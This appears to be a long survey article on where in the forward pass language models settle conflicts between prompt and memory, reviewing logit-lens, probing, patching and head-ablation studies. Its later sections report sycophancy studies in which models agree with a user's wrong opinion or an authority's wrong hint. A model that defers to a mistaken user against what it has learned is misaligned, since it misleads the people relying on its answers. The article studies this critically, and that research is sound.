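# Where in the forward pass language and vision-language models choose between conflicting sources

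## How a transformer combines sources, and what a switch could mean

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It assigns every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Its predictions draw on the prompt, which may include a retrieved document, an image, an instruction or earlier turns of a conversation, and on the model's weights. The weights are numbers that training adjusts until the network predicts its training text well, and in the process they come to store many facts.

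The prompt and the model's training usually support the same answer. When sources disagree, researchers call it a knowledge conflict. The kind they study most is context–memory conflict, in which the prompt supports one answer and the model's training supports another. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example. A model trained before the 2026 football World Cup final has learned that Argentina's men are world champions, so a user who wants a current answer has to put Spain's victory into the prompt. The model should follow the prompt in that case, but not when the prompt contains a planted falsehood. Similar conflicts arise when an image contradicts common knowledge, or when a prompt contains two instructions that no single answer can satisfy.

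Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts, look for the place where such a conflict is settled. Papers report a layer, a range of layers or a few components at which one source starts to determine the answer. All of these can be called "switch points", but the term covers at least three different things, and some of the apparent disagreement between papers comes from comparing measurements of different ones.

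### One prompt, layer by layer

For the prompt "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?", the memory answer is Paris, which the model gives from its weights when no conflicting source is present. Many papers call this the "parametric answer". The context answer is London, which the prompt states.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models, a token's vector can take in information only from its own position and earlier ones, so only the second "France" can draw on "London". The model makes its prediction from the vector of the last token, here the question mark, so information must reach that position to affect the answer.

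Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads, often dozens of them side by side, copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Part of a head's weights determines how strongly it draws on each earlier token, and another part determines what it carries over from there. The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron; some papers say feed-forward network) transforms each token's vector separately and supplies much of the recalled factual knowledge. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in:

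x(l) = x(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Here x(l) is a token's vector after layer l. The running sum is called the residual stream, and analysing transformers through it goes back largely to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A vision-language model usually works the same way, with an image encoder that turns patches of the picture into further vectors in the sequence.

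After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix with one row per vocabulary item. The result is a score for each item, called a logit, and a standard function (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. Write u(Paris) and u(London) for the two rows that matter. Apart from a normalisation step, the gap between the answers is then

score(London) − score(Paris) = [u(London) − u(Paris)] · [x(0) + the sum over all layers of attention(l) + MLP(l)]

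Because the expression is a sum, we can calculate how many points each head and MLP adds to or subtracts from each city's score. This method is called direct logit attribution, and *MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for such experiments, lists it among the field's standard tools. It doesn't explain why a component made its contribution. A head in layer 20 may add five points to London only because of what a head in layer 10 wrote to the stream.

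### How a remembered fact reaches the last token

Without the false first sentence, the model has to produce Paris from its weights. The standard account of how it does so comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested two older models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), on about 1,200 queries for each that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". They blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens. They did this across a few neighbouring layers at a time, because information can pass between these tokens at a layer just before the block.

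Blocking the last token's access to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its access to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest drop at earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information about the relation first and about the subject later.

By then the subject's own vector has changed a lot. Geva and colleagues projected it onto the vocabulary and found that close to half of its 50 top-scoring words were related to the subject; for "Iron Man" they included Marvel, Ultron and Stark. Zeroing the early MLPs at that position reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while zeroing the attention output there reduced it by less than 30%. So early and middle MLPs add many kinds of facts to the vector at the entity's last token, and later attention heads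 extract the one that fits the relation and carry it to the final position. These heads do more than copy the subject's top-scoring word, since when attention output ranked the right attribute first, that attribute ranked on average only about 1,000th in the subject's own vector. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, attention output in at least one layer had the final answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for MLP output.

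*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) still presents recall in much this form, as an idealisation. Two qualifications matter for conflicts. First, some heads store facts as well as moving information. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extraction events (39.3% in GPT-J), Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights encoded the pairing of subject and attribute. Second, the components responsible for recall vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) repeated the knock-out experiments across architectures and found that recall in Qwen-based models depends mainly on early attention layers, so a layer number from one family is a poor guide to another.

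When the prompt again includes the false first sentence, information can reach the last token by two routes. One runs through the enriched vector of "France" and carries "Paris". On the other, attention heads copy "London" directly from the false sentence, which requires no stored knowledge about France. Both routes add their output to the same sum.

### The main methods

The logit lens applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer, as though the network ended there, and shows which answer leads at that depth. For example, it can measure how far ahead "London" is after layer 15. nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020), with the caveat that it reveals only some of what the activations hold. It misses anything in the residual stream that does not yet resemble a word the model is about to produce.

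A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations, such as whether the prompt contradicts the model's memory. It can show whether that information is present at a given layer, but not whether the model uses it. For this reason, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of these methods, rates the causal strength of probing as weak.

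Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average, to test whether the behaviour depends on that component. Geva and colleagues used a variant that removes a connection by blocking attention. Ablation supports causal claims, but a network with a part missing may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the question.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an internal activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) calls the two prompts "clean" and "counterfactual". The method tests whether the activation at a given layer and token carries the difference between those two prompts, so a different pair can give a different result. Path patching is a narrower version that replaces only what one chosen component passes to another.

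Steering changes activations during generation, usually by adding a vector, to shift the model's behaviour. It shows whether intervening at a site can control the answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that steering can use the same operations as ablation or patching and differ only in purpose. Changing the answer by steering at a site does not prove that the model ordinarily chooses between sources there. Geva and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers changed a stored fact by editing weights outside the places where localisation methods had put it.

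### Three meanings of a switch

A hypothetical ten-layer model processing the France prompt shows how the meanings differ. The numbers below are invented to make the sums easy, and each total is the score an answer has reached at the last token.

| Layer | What the layer adds at the last token | Paris | London | Effect of the "Rome" patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | nothing relevant | 0 | 0 | 0% |
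| 3 | a "use the prompt" signal, worth no points to either city | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | nothing relevant | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | Paris +5, London +2 | 5 | 2 | 25% |
| 6 | Paris +3, London +3 | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| 7 | Paris +1, London +2 | 9 | 7 | 88% |
| 8 | nothing relevant | 9 | 7 | 88% |
| 9 | Paris −3 (an MLP), London +1 (a head) | 6 | 8 | 100% |
| 10 | nothing relevant | 6 | 8 | 100% |

The crossover layer is the first layer at which the logit lens shows one answer stably overtaking the other. Here it is layer 9. Paris leads from layer 5 through layer 8, so someone reading the lens would conclude that Paris was the model's answer until almost the end. Late separation is common in real models. When Fouilhé and colleagues applied the lens to 31 of them on prompts about world capitals, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

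The critical window is the range of layers over which patching gains most of its effect on the answer. Suppose a researcher runs a second prompt, identical except that it names Rome as the capital of France, and copies the last token's vector from that run into the London run after a chosen layer. The final column gives the share of London's eight points that turn into points for Rome. The share is zero through layer 4 and reaches 88% by layer 7, so the window is layers 5 to 7. In those layers the heads bring the prompt's city to the last token, while the lens still shows Paris ahead.

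The selection signal is an internal variable that determines which source the later layers fetch the answer from. In the example it appears at layer 3. Suppose that without it the heads in layers 5, 6 and 7 would each add only one point to London and layer 9 would add nothing. Paris would then win by 9 to 3. The logit lens doesn't show the signal at layer 3, because the signal adds to neither city's score, but a probe might detect it.

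Patching might also point to a different layer if the second prompt were different. If that prompt says "Answer from your own knowledge" and so never sets the signal, copying its last-token vector after layer 3 is enough to change the answer to Paris. The same method on the same model now gives a window at layer 3 instead of layers 5 to 7. Ablation can also point to several layers. London wins by two points, so the answer flips if we remove the signal in layer 3, the head that copies London in layer 6, or the MLP that lowers Paris in layer 9. A paper could truthfully report any of the three as necessary.

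The arithmetic does not require a selection signal, so whether a real model contains one is an open question in each case. Two routes could each add points to their own answer until the larger total won, without anything in the network representing "trust the prompt". A model that worked this way would still have a crossover layer and a critical window. Minder, Du and colleagues (2025), who use the same France-and-London conflict in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, instead hypothesize that there is a selection signal. They argue that a model able to follow either source on request must retrieve the memory answer, retrieve the context answer, and decide between them. If the decision is a separate step, it could have its own location in the network.

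### What any internal account has to explain

Which source wins depends heavily on how the conflict is worded. In early experiments, researchers swapped a name inside an existing passage, and models ignored the altered document about 47% of the time. In other experiments, researchers wrote fluent false passages, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to coherence, since a swapped name fits poorly with the rest of its passage, but this explanation is based on comparing other people's studies. Fouilhé and colleagues tested the effect more directly by replacing a one-line false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborates it. The share of answers that followed the context rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points and a range of 1 to 57. Researchers also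 use this contrast to test whether attention heads keep their roles.

Coherence cannot be the full explanation even there. In Pythia-2.8B, a small open research model, context answers rose from 29% to 93% when the same team inserted 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the false claim and the question. In several Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the same filler reduced context answers by as much as 38.8 percentage points. The form of the question had the largest effect. Qwen3-14B never gave the memory answer when the prompt used a plain question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the question became an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". A crossover layer measured on one template may therefore not generalize to other templates.

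How familiar a subject is also matters, though the effect depends on the set-up. Jeripity Venkata drew 450 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about people and creative works, and sorted them into three tiers by the Wikipedia traffic of their subject. Five models were then given a false sentence under different conditions. In one, the sentence preceded the question. In another, the model had already given its own answer in an earlier turn. In a further experiment on 100 questions, the models were told which source to use. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the false answer.

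| Model | False sentence alone, famous facts | After own answer, obscure facts | After own answer, famous facts | Told to use own knowledge, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

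With the false sentence alone, a fact's fame made almost no difference except in Llama. When models had already given an answer, they followed the false sentence less often if the fact was famous, though this effect was slight in Gemini. At least for the closed models, the earlier answer had to be an actual turn in the conversation to make them less likely to follow the false sentence. GPT-5.5 followed it 98.2% of the time when the prompt merely told it what it had said earlier, compared with 84.0% when it had actually answered earlier.

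Some of the familiarity effect may come from facts the models never learned. Without any document, the five models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, and Jeripity Venkata's main analysis does not control for this. Fouilhé and colleagues had the same problem with several small models, which recalled no book authors and so had no remembered answer that could conflict with the prompt. Their frequency effect was clear in only 17 of the 31 models and disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, possibly because very long training had taught these two even the rarer facts well.

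Planted falsehoods are an unusual input for a model. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) instead used questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory and supplied a genuine document containing the right answer. Across three open models and six datasets, the models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1–6.2% of cases, though these wrong memories may also have been weak. They kept it more often when it also appeared in the document. Deliberately adding the wrong answer to the prompt, under the label "Unrelated text", raised the rate for Llama2-7B on one dataset from 1.4% to 12.5%. The memory and context routes are evidently not independent, since a word in the prompt can reinforce the answer from memory.

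The instruction made the biggest difference in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. All five models gave the false answer essentially every time when they were told to answer only from the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the three closed models gave the false answer only 6% to 12% of the time, while Llama and DeepSeek complied much less. The document and the stored fact were the same in both conditions, so something must carry the instruction to the components that fetch the answer, as a selection signal would. But a simple on–off signal does not fit the figures. Llama still adopted the false answer for 55.9% of obscure facts and 27.3% of famous ones when told to use its own knowledge, so the strength of the memory matters even when the prompt names the source to use.

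## Reading the leading answer out of intermediate layers

The logit lens and probes are the easiest way to look for a switch point because they leave the model's computation unchanged. Researchers give a model conflicting sources, read every layer, and note where the two answers separate. They have done this with conflicts in text, images that contradict the model's memory, and clashing instructions. In several of the text studies, the correct answer is readable at a middle layer, but the model then gives a wrong one. This finding bears on honesty, but the readings alone don't establish that the model believed the correct answer and then overrode it.

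### Copying against recall

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study, tested GPT-2 small (12 layers) and Pythia-6.9B (32 layers) on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the context answer is Google and the memory answer is Apple. The 10,000 prompts came from CounterFact, a collection of facts paired with plausible falsehoods. GPT-2 gave the context answer 96% of the time and Pythia about 70%.

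Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens at every token. In GPT-2's early layers, "Apple" was most readable at the subject, "iPhone", and "Google" was most readable at the false word. At the last token, both answers' scores rose together, from below 1 to around 15. The context answer scored higher after the fifth layer and its lead kept growing, so on average neither answer overtook an established leader.

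Layers 0 to 4 favoured neither answer. In later layers, most of the context answer's lead came from attention heads rather than MLPs, and a few heads accounted for much of attention's contribution. Two heads in layers 10 and 11 worked in the opposite direction and supplied almost 70% of all the support for the memory answer. Unexpectedly, they did this by attending to the context answer, "Google", and lowering its score, while doing little to raise the score of the memory answer, "Apple".

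To test this, the team multiplied those two heads' attention to the false word by five. GPT-2's memory answers rose from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia raised its memory answers from 30% to 50%. Removing the two GPT-2 heads cut memory answers from 4.1% to 0.7%. So the heads can control the outcome, at least on these prompts.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments and found a flaw in the data. Every prompt was supposed to concern a fact the model could recall, but GPT-2 ranked the right answer first on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts (Pythia did so on 9,137). After they filtered the prompts properly, the main results held in both models: the competing answers separated late, attention contributed the larger share, and a few heads were specialised.

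The finding that the memory answer is strong at the subject looked weaker. Over half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and many of the product names contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". In domains where the name doesn't reveal the answer, the memory answer was not strong at the subject. This doesn't contradict Geva and colleagues' account of recall, since a fact can be present in the subject's vector and still be hard to see through the lens.

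The replication also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model with 32 layers, and got different results. Neither answer was readable in the first 15 layers. Heads and MLPs added little to either score until about layer 23, and the final layer alone supplied roughly half of both final scores. One head clearly favoured the context answer, while support for the memory answer was scattered over many heads. Switching off that head, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the memory answer, raised memory answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues leave open whether Llama really spreads the computation over more components or the lens misses the components that matter.

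Rewording the prompt had about as much effect as the attention change. When the prompt asked "What company developed iPhone?" instead of repeating the false sentence, GPT-2's share of memory answers rose from 5% to 50%. The original prompt therefore largely measures how readily a model completes a sentence it has just seen. Combining the question format with the attention change raised the share to 94%, but that figure excludes more than 1,300 of the 4,329 prompts, on which the modified model gave neither the memory answer nor the false one.

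### Probing for the conflict and for its outcome

A model could detect a contradiction before either answer is readable. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, looked for this with probes on the last token of Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers. They first recorded the model's answer to each question without a document. They then gave it a document that either supported or contradicted this answer, and trained a probe at each layer to tell the two cases apart. The probes were no better than guessing in the early layers, began to improve around layer 8, and peaked at about 90% accuracy at layer 14.

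A second set of probes used only the contradicting documents and predicted whether the model would give the context answer or the memory answer. These probes improved until about layer 16, or about layer 17 in Llama2-7B. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model detects a conflict before it selects a source. They also found that when the model went on to give the context answer, the last token's vector was more skewed between layers 20 and 30, with more of its size in a few large entries.

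The order is suggestive, but both probes' results have simpler possible explanations. The main dataset, NQSwap, creates false documents by swapping a name in a real passage, so a probe could distinguish them from real ones by how poorly the new name fits, even if the model never compares the document with its memory. The trend also appeared on two other datasets with Llama2-7B, so a quirk of NQSwap is less likely to explain it fully. A stronger control would use documents that contradict facts the model never learned, so the model would have no conflicting memory.

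Attention heads may already be moving the answer to the last token by layer 16. If so, the second probe predicts the winner by reading traces of that answer. A signal that selects the answer would then have to appear earlier, and a probe that detected it couldn't show that later layers used it.

### Accurate in the middle, wrong at the end

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) created a conflict with mislabelled examples. Their prompts contained up to 40 short labelled texts, followed by a new text to classify. In the misleading version the labels were consistently wrong, so every positive review, for instance, was labelled "negative". The examples therefore supported a different label than the ordinary meaning of the words did. The team ran 11 models on 14 classification datasets and used the lens to measure accuracy at each layer.

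In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong, but the two conditions then diverged sharply. Halawi and colleagues define the "critical layer" as the point where the gap between them reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this point fell between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It fell at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama2-7B. The critical layer is found by comparing two prompts without patching, so it differs from a crossover layer, which is found by comparing two answers, and from a critical window, which is found by patching.

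With wrong examples, accuracy then fell over the remaining layers. Stopping the model early gave better answers, an effect the team calls overthinking. The table gives the average accuracy (%) of three models when run in full and when stopped after a middle layer (layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 of 48 in GPT2-XL, and 32 of 44 in GPT-NeoX).

| Model | Wrong examples, full model | Wrong examples, stopped early | Right examples, full model | Right examples, stopped early |
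|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Stopping early has a large effect only in GPT-J, and even there it recovers only about 10 of the 28 points lost to the wrong examples. At layer 16, GPT-J is still wrong more often than right. In GPT-NeoX, the gain is smaller than the standard error.

Attention heads account for nearly all of the effect in GPT-J. Removing only the late heads raised accuracy to 47.6%, while removing only the late MLPs left it at 38.0%. The team then identified five heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new text. Zeroing these heads, about 1% of the model's total, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect labels, and 15.1% when only half the labels were wrong. The team selected the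 heads using a toy dataset, and zeroing them still reduced the gap on the 14 real ones, which is good evidence that they copy false labels in general.

Halawi and colleagues conjectured that the model has the right answer internally but outputs the wrong one. One of their checks supports a version of this. When they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" in a film-review dataset with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B", stopping at an earlier layer no longer beat guessing when the examples in the prompt were wrongly labeled. The middle-layer accuracy therefore depends on what the label words mean, which the model can only have learned in training.

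Two other details weaken the conjecture. Stopping at the critical layer also improved accuracy on most datasets when all the examples were *correct*, so late layers can lower accuracy even when there are no false examples to imitate. The accuracy figures are also calibrated. In a two-label task, an answer counts as correct if the right label's probability is above that label's median for the dataset, even if the other label has the higher probability. The results show that a middle layer carries useful information about the right label, but not that the model was about to output it.

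Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested models on tasks they could not answer from memory. The models had to work out a hidden rule, such as which arithmetic operation a set of examples used, and could only guess without the examples. Corrupting a single example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58, and accuracy still fell when the other seven examples were correct. On the arithmetic task, when the corruption turned a right answer from Qwen3-4B into a wrong one, the new answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time.

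Probes found both rules in the early and middle layers, but the lens gave neither rule appreciable probability until the late layers. For the lens, Jiao and colleagues reworded the prompt so that the model had to name the rule. With one bad example, the correct rule reached an average probability of 0.39 at the last layer, and the corrupted rule reached 0.22. The corrupted rule's average probability rose late but never exceeded the correct rule's, which was higher at nearly every layer where either was visible. These averages can't show what happened on the individual prompts that went wrong.

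They also removed two groups of attention heads: early ones whose output changed most when an example they attended to was corrupted, and late ones that shifted most towards the corrupted rule. The largest relative improvements were 11.1% and 10.3%, each in one small model. No removal improved Qwen3-4B by more than 2% or Llama-3.1-8B by more than 5%, though removing random heads made every model worse.

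The conflict also shows up late when both conflicting facts come from training. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained GPT2-XL on contradictory biographies. Its lens readings became less certain than those of a conflict-free copy only from layer 40 of 48 onward.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. It creates a conflict much like the one between memory and a document, except that the false claim is presented as someone's opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", before multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Seven models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 47% to 95%.

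Wang and colleagues then used the lens to track the correct letter and the user's letter through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Neither had a clear advantage in layers 1 to 10. The runs with and without a user opinion diverged between layers 16 and 19, and they place the turning point at about layer 19. Their score rescales each layer so that the top letter always gets 1 and the bottom letter 0, so a trivial difference in an early layer can look as large as a decisive one in a late layer.

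The curves show that an opinion in the prompt prevents the model from ever developing the strong preference for the correct answer that it would otherwise form. The paper describes this accurately, but its title suggests that the model reaches the truth and then discards it.

The paper's causal test doesn't show where this happens. Copying the activations of a no-opinion run into an opinion run reduced agreement by 36% in Llama, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. But the patch was at layer 32, the model's last, where copying the state is close to copying the finished answer, so almost any difference between two runs would have produced a positive result.

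Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) do report a crossover in a later study, *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*. They gave three models medical exam questions followed by a wrong hint attributed to someone with a stated level of training. They then looked for the first layer from which the hinted letter's probability stayed at least 0.05 above the correct letter's. When the hint was attributed to a "Board-Certified Physician", this was layer 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. In Gemma, the readings before that layer closely followed those from the run without a hint, and then the correct letter's probability collapsed.

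The order of information in the prompt may explain why the two studies differ. Joswin and colleagues put the hint after the question, so the vectors for the question and its options can't contain information from the hint. Wang and colleagues put the opinion first, where it can influence how the model processes every later word.

The two groups also report different effects of claimed expertise. Wang and colleagues found that a user's claimed level of knowledge changed agreement by at most 4.4% in any model. Joswin and colleagues found that a hint's effect rose steeply with the source's expertise. A physician's hint cut accuracy from roughly 60% to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma, while the same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect. The prompts differ in too many ways to explain the disagreement. In Wang's prompts, users describe themselves across many subjects,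 while Joswin's cite a third person with a medical title on medical questions.

Joswin and colleagues also tried to isolate the hint's effect as a vector. For each question, they subtracted the last token's activation without the hint from its activation with the hint, both at the crossover layer. Adding this difference to a run without a hint changed 63–82% of answers to the hinted letter. Adding the average difference over all questions did no better than adding a random vector. They conclude there is no general "trust the expert" direction. That may be too strong, because hints naming different letters would partly cancel out in the average. The result does show that the activation carries the particular answer by the crossover layer, as one would expect if the model had chosen earlier.

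### From a readable answer to an overridden belief

An early reading may be wrong. Using the lens means assuming that a middle layer already stores information in the format the output step requires, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a critical limitation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) showed that the plain lens is also biased, giving some words more probability than the final layer does, and that this lasts until the very end of the network. The paper's remedy, the tuned lens, adds a small trained translation step for each layer before the output step. The choice of lens matters most in early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), common words dominated the tuned lens's early predictions but were a minority of the plain lens's.

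A slight early lead for one letter means little by itself. Comparing the same letters at the same layer, with and without the false claim, is safer because much of the bias affects both runs equally. Halawi and colleagues note that the inventors of the tuned lens, a better method, also saw overthinking when they used it on further models. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a study of sycophancy during step-by-step reasoning, trained a tuned lens for each of its three open models.

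The lens also misses information that isn't yet word-like, a limit that *PatchLens* (2026) notes too. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a case where this limit changes the conclusion. The study selected questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly on their own but incorrectly after a user gave a wrong opinion. Through the lens, the probabilities of all four answer letters stayed near 25% until layer 16, after which the probability of the model's eventual answer rose sharply. This matches the earlier lens studies.

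They then patched the last token's vector from the run without an opinion into the run with one, layer by layer, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. For comparison, they patched the same vector into another run without an opinion, in which swapping the letters of two options had changed the correct letter. Patching began to restore the correct answer at about layer 12 in the opinion run, but had almost no effect before layer 17 in the swapped-letter run. The opinion had therefore reached the last token several layers before any answer was readable there.

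The user's opinion acts first, in a form the lens can't detect, and influences which answer the later heads retrieve. "Overridden" implies the opposite order. In Llama, removing a small set of early heads that carry the opinion eliminated most of the agreement with the user and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads. Mostly the same heads were involved when the user described the answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". These heads seem to carry a reference to one answer, which is similar to a selection signal but more specific because it identifies an answer rather than a source.

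Probes have the opposite weakness, because they detect information at almost every layer. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) trained probes at 11 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, from layer 5 to layer 29, to distinguish agreeing, neutral and rejecting cases. Accuracy was between 94.5% and 97.3% at all 11, so these results don't identify the layer where the model chooses the sycophantic answer.

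Many of these studies used Llama 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B, which both have 32 layers, so their results can be compared. However, the tasks differ, and some papers count layers from zero.

| Study | Method | What happens | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* | Probe | Agreement is detectable | 5 to 29 |
| Chen and colleagues | Patching | The opinion starts to affect the answer | about 12 |
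| Zhao and colleagues | Probe | Detection of a contradicting document peaks | 14 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Probe | Prediction of the winning source peaks | about 16 |
| Chen and colleagues | Logit lens | The answers separate | after 16 |
| Joswin and colleagues | Logit lens | The hinted answer takes a stable lead | 17 |
| Wang and colleagues | Logit lens | The user's answer becomes dominant | about 19 |
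| Dotsinski and colleagues | Logit attribution | Heads and MLPs start adding much to either answer | about 23 |

The three lens results on sycophancy fall within a few layers of each other despite different questions and prompts. Results differ more between methods. Even within one paper, Chen and colleagues' two methods give results about five layers apart.

Probes can also mislead about what information a model has lost. Joswin and colleagues trained probes to read the correct letter from runs without a hint, then applied them to runs with one. In Gemma, on questions where the hint changed the answer, accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5% after the crossover layer. They call this erasure of the model's knowledge. But guessing would have scored 25%, so the probe was reading the hinted letter with confidence. In the runs used to train the probe, the correct letter was often also the answer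 the model was about to give. A probe that had learned to read the upcoming answer would fail in this way whether or not the correct answer survived elsewhere in the vector. Training a new probe on the hinted runs would be a better test. One of the paper's examples also counts against complete erasure. When asked to reason in steps, Gemma derived the right laboratory values despite the hint, then chose an option that contradicted them.

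Even a reliable reading of a leading answer would not establish that the model holds a belief. A belief about a fact should affect more than one task, and a score for the letter "C" at layer 20 can't show whether it does. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, comes closer by comparing two tasks in twelve open models. One set of prompts contained users' right and wrong opinions, and the other contained plain true and false statements. Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output differed within each set, and the two lists of top heads overlapped by 67% in the median model. Zeroing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

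Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway. The experiment shows that heads sensitive to falsehood help Gemma resist a mistaken user, but it doesn't show that, when the model agreed, those heads had produced a clear error signal that later layers didn't use. Chen and colleagues add that contrasting right with wrong opinions will tend to find heads that track truth and miss those that carry the opinion. The control is also uninformative in Qwen3-8B, where accuracy at judging facts was 50% before and after, which is chance for a true-or-false question. Despite the title, Pandey defines "lying" as a measurable difference between activations for true and false statements and makes no claim about knowledge or intent.

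"Overridden" fits better when the user only asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, because the correct answer is already in the conversation and can be suppressed. Chen and colleagues found that this question activates a largely different set of heads. Several of them encode the model's original answer, and their output makes the model less likely to repeat it.

It is also unclear whether the true answer typically leads in the middle layers of larger models. In Pandey's lens measurements on three models, the mid-layer excess fell from 127% in Gemma-2-2B to zero in Llama-3.1-70B. Halawi and colleagues saw no such trend with size, but their largest model had 20 billion parameters.

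## Removing attention heads that favour memory or context

The logit lens shows when one answer becomes more likely than the other, but not which components are responsible. To find these, researchers remove or rescale individual attention heads and check whether the answer changes. Early studies concluded that in the later layers, some heads bring the memory answer to the last token, others bring the context answer, and the model gives the answer with the larger total contribution. Later work confirmed that a few heads can determine the answer, but also found heads that switch from favouring one source to favouring the other when the false claim takes a different form.

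### One head for world capitals

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) introduced the idea of "memory heads" and "context heads" in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They combined 248 countries with false capitals to make 62,992 prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". For each of the 384 heads in their main model, Pythia-1.4B, they used direct logit attribution to calculate how far its output favoured one city over the other. A few heads consistently favoured either the true capital or the one in the prompt. The measure can't distinguish a head that raises the logit of "Warsaw" from one that lowers the logit of the prompt's answer, "London", as the two GPT-2 heads in Ortu and colleagues' study did with the answers in their prompts.

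Yu and colleagues then rescaled the candidate heads. Head 7 in layer 15, a memory head, had the largest effect. Multiplying its output by −0.7, which reverses and shrinks it, raised context answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut memory answers from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head raised memory answers only to 50%, possibly because the MLPs also store facts that attention alone can't supply.

Part of the rise in context answers may come from a change in how the model phrased its replies. Before the intervention, about 31% of responses named neither city, and most of those just repeated the country's name. Afterwards, about 10% named neither city. The share of replies beginning "The capital of [country] is" rose from 13% to 91%, and 92% of those replies gave the context answer. A model that starts copying the false sentence is likely to finish it. Yu and colleagues suggest this explanation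 but didn't test it.

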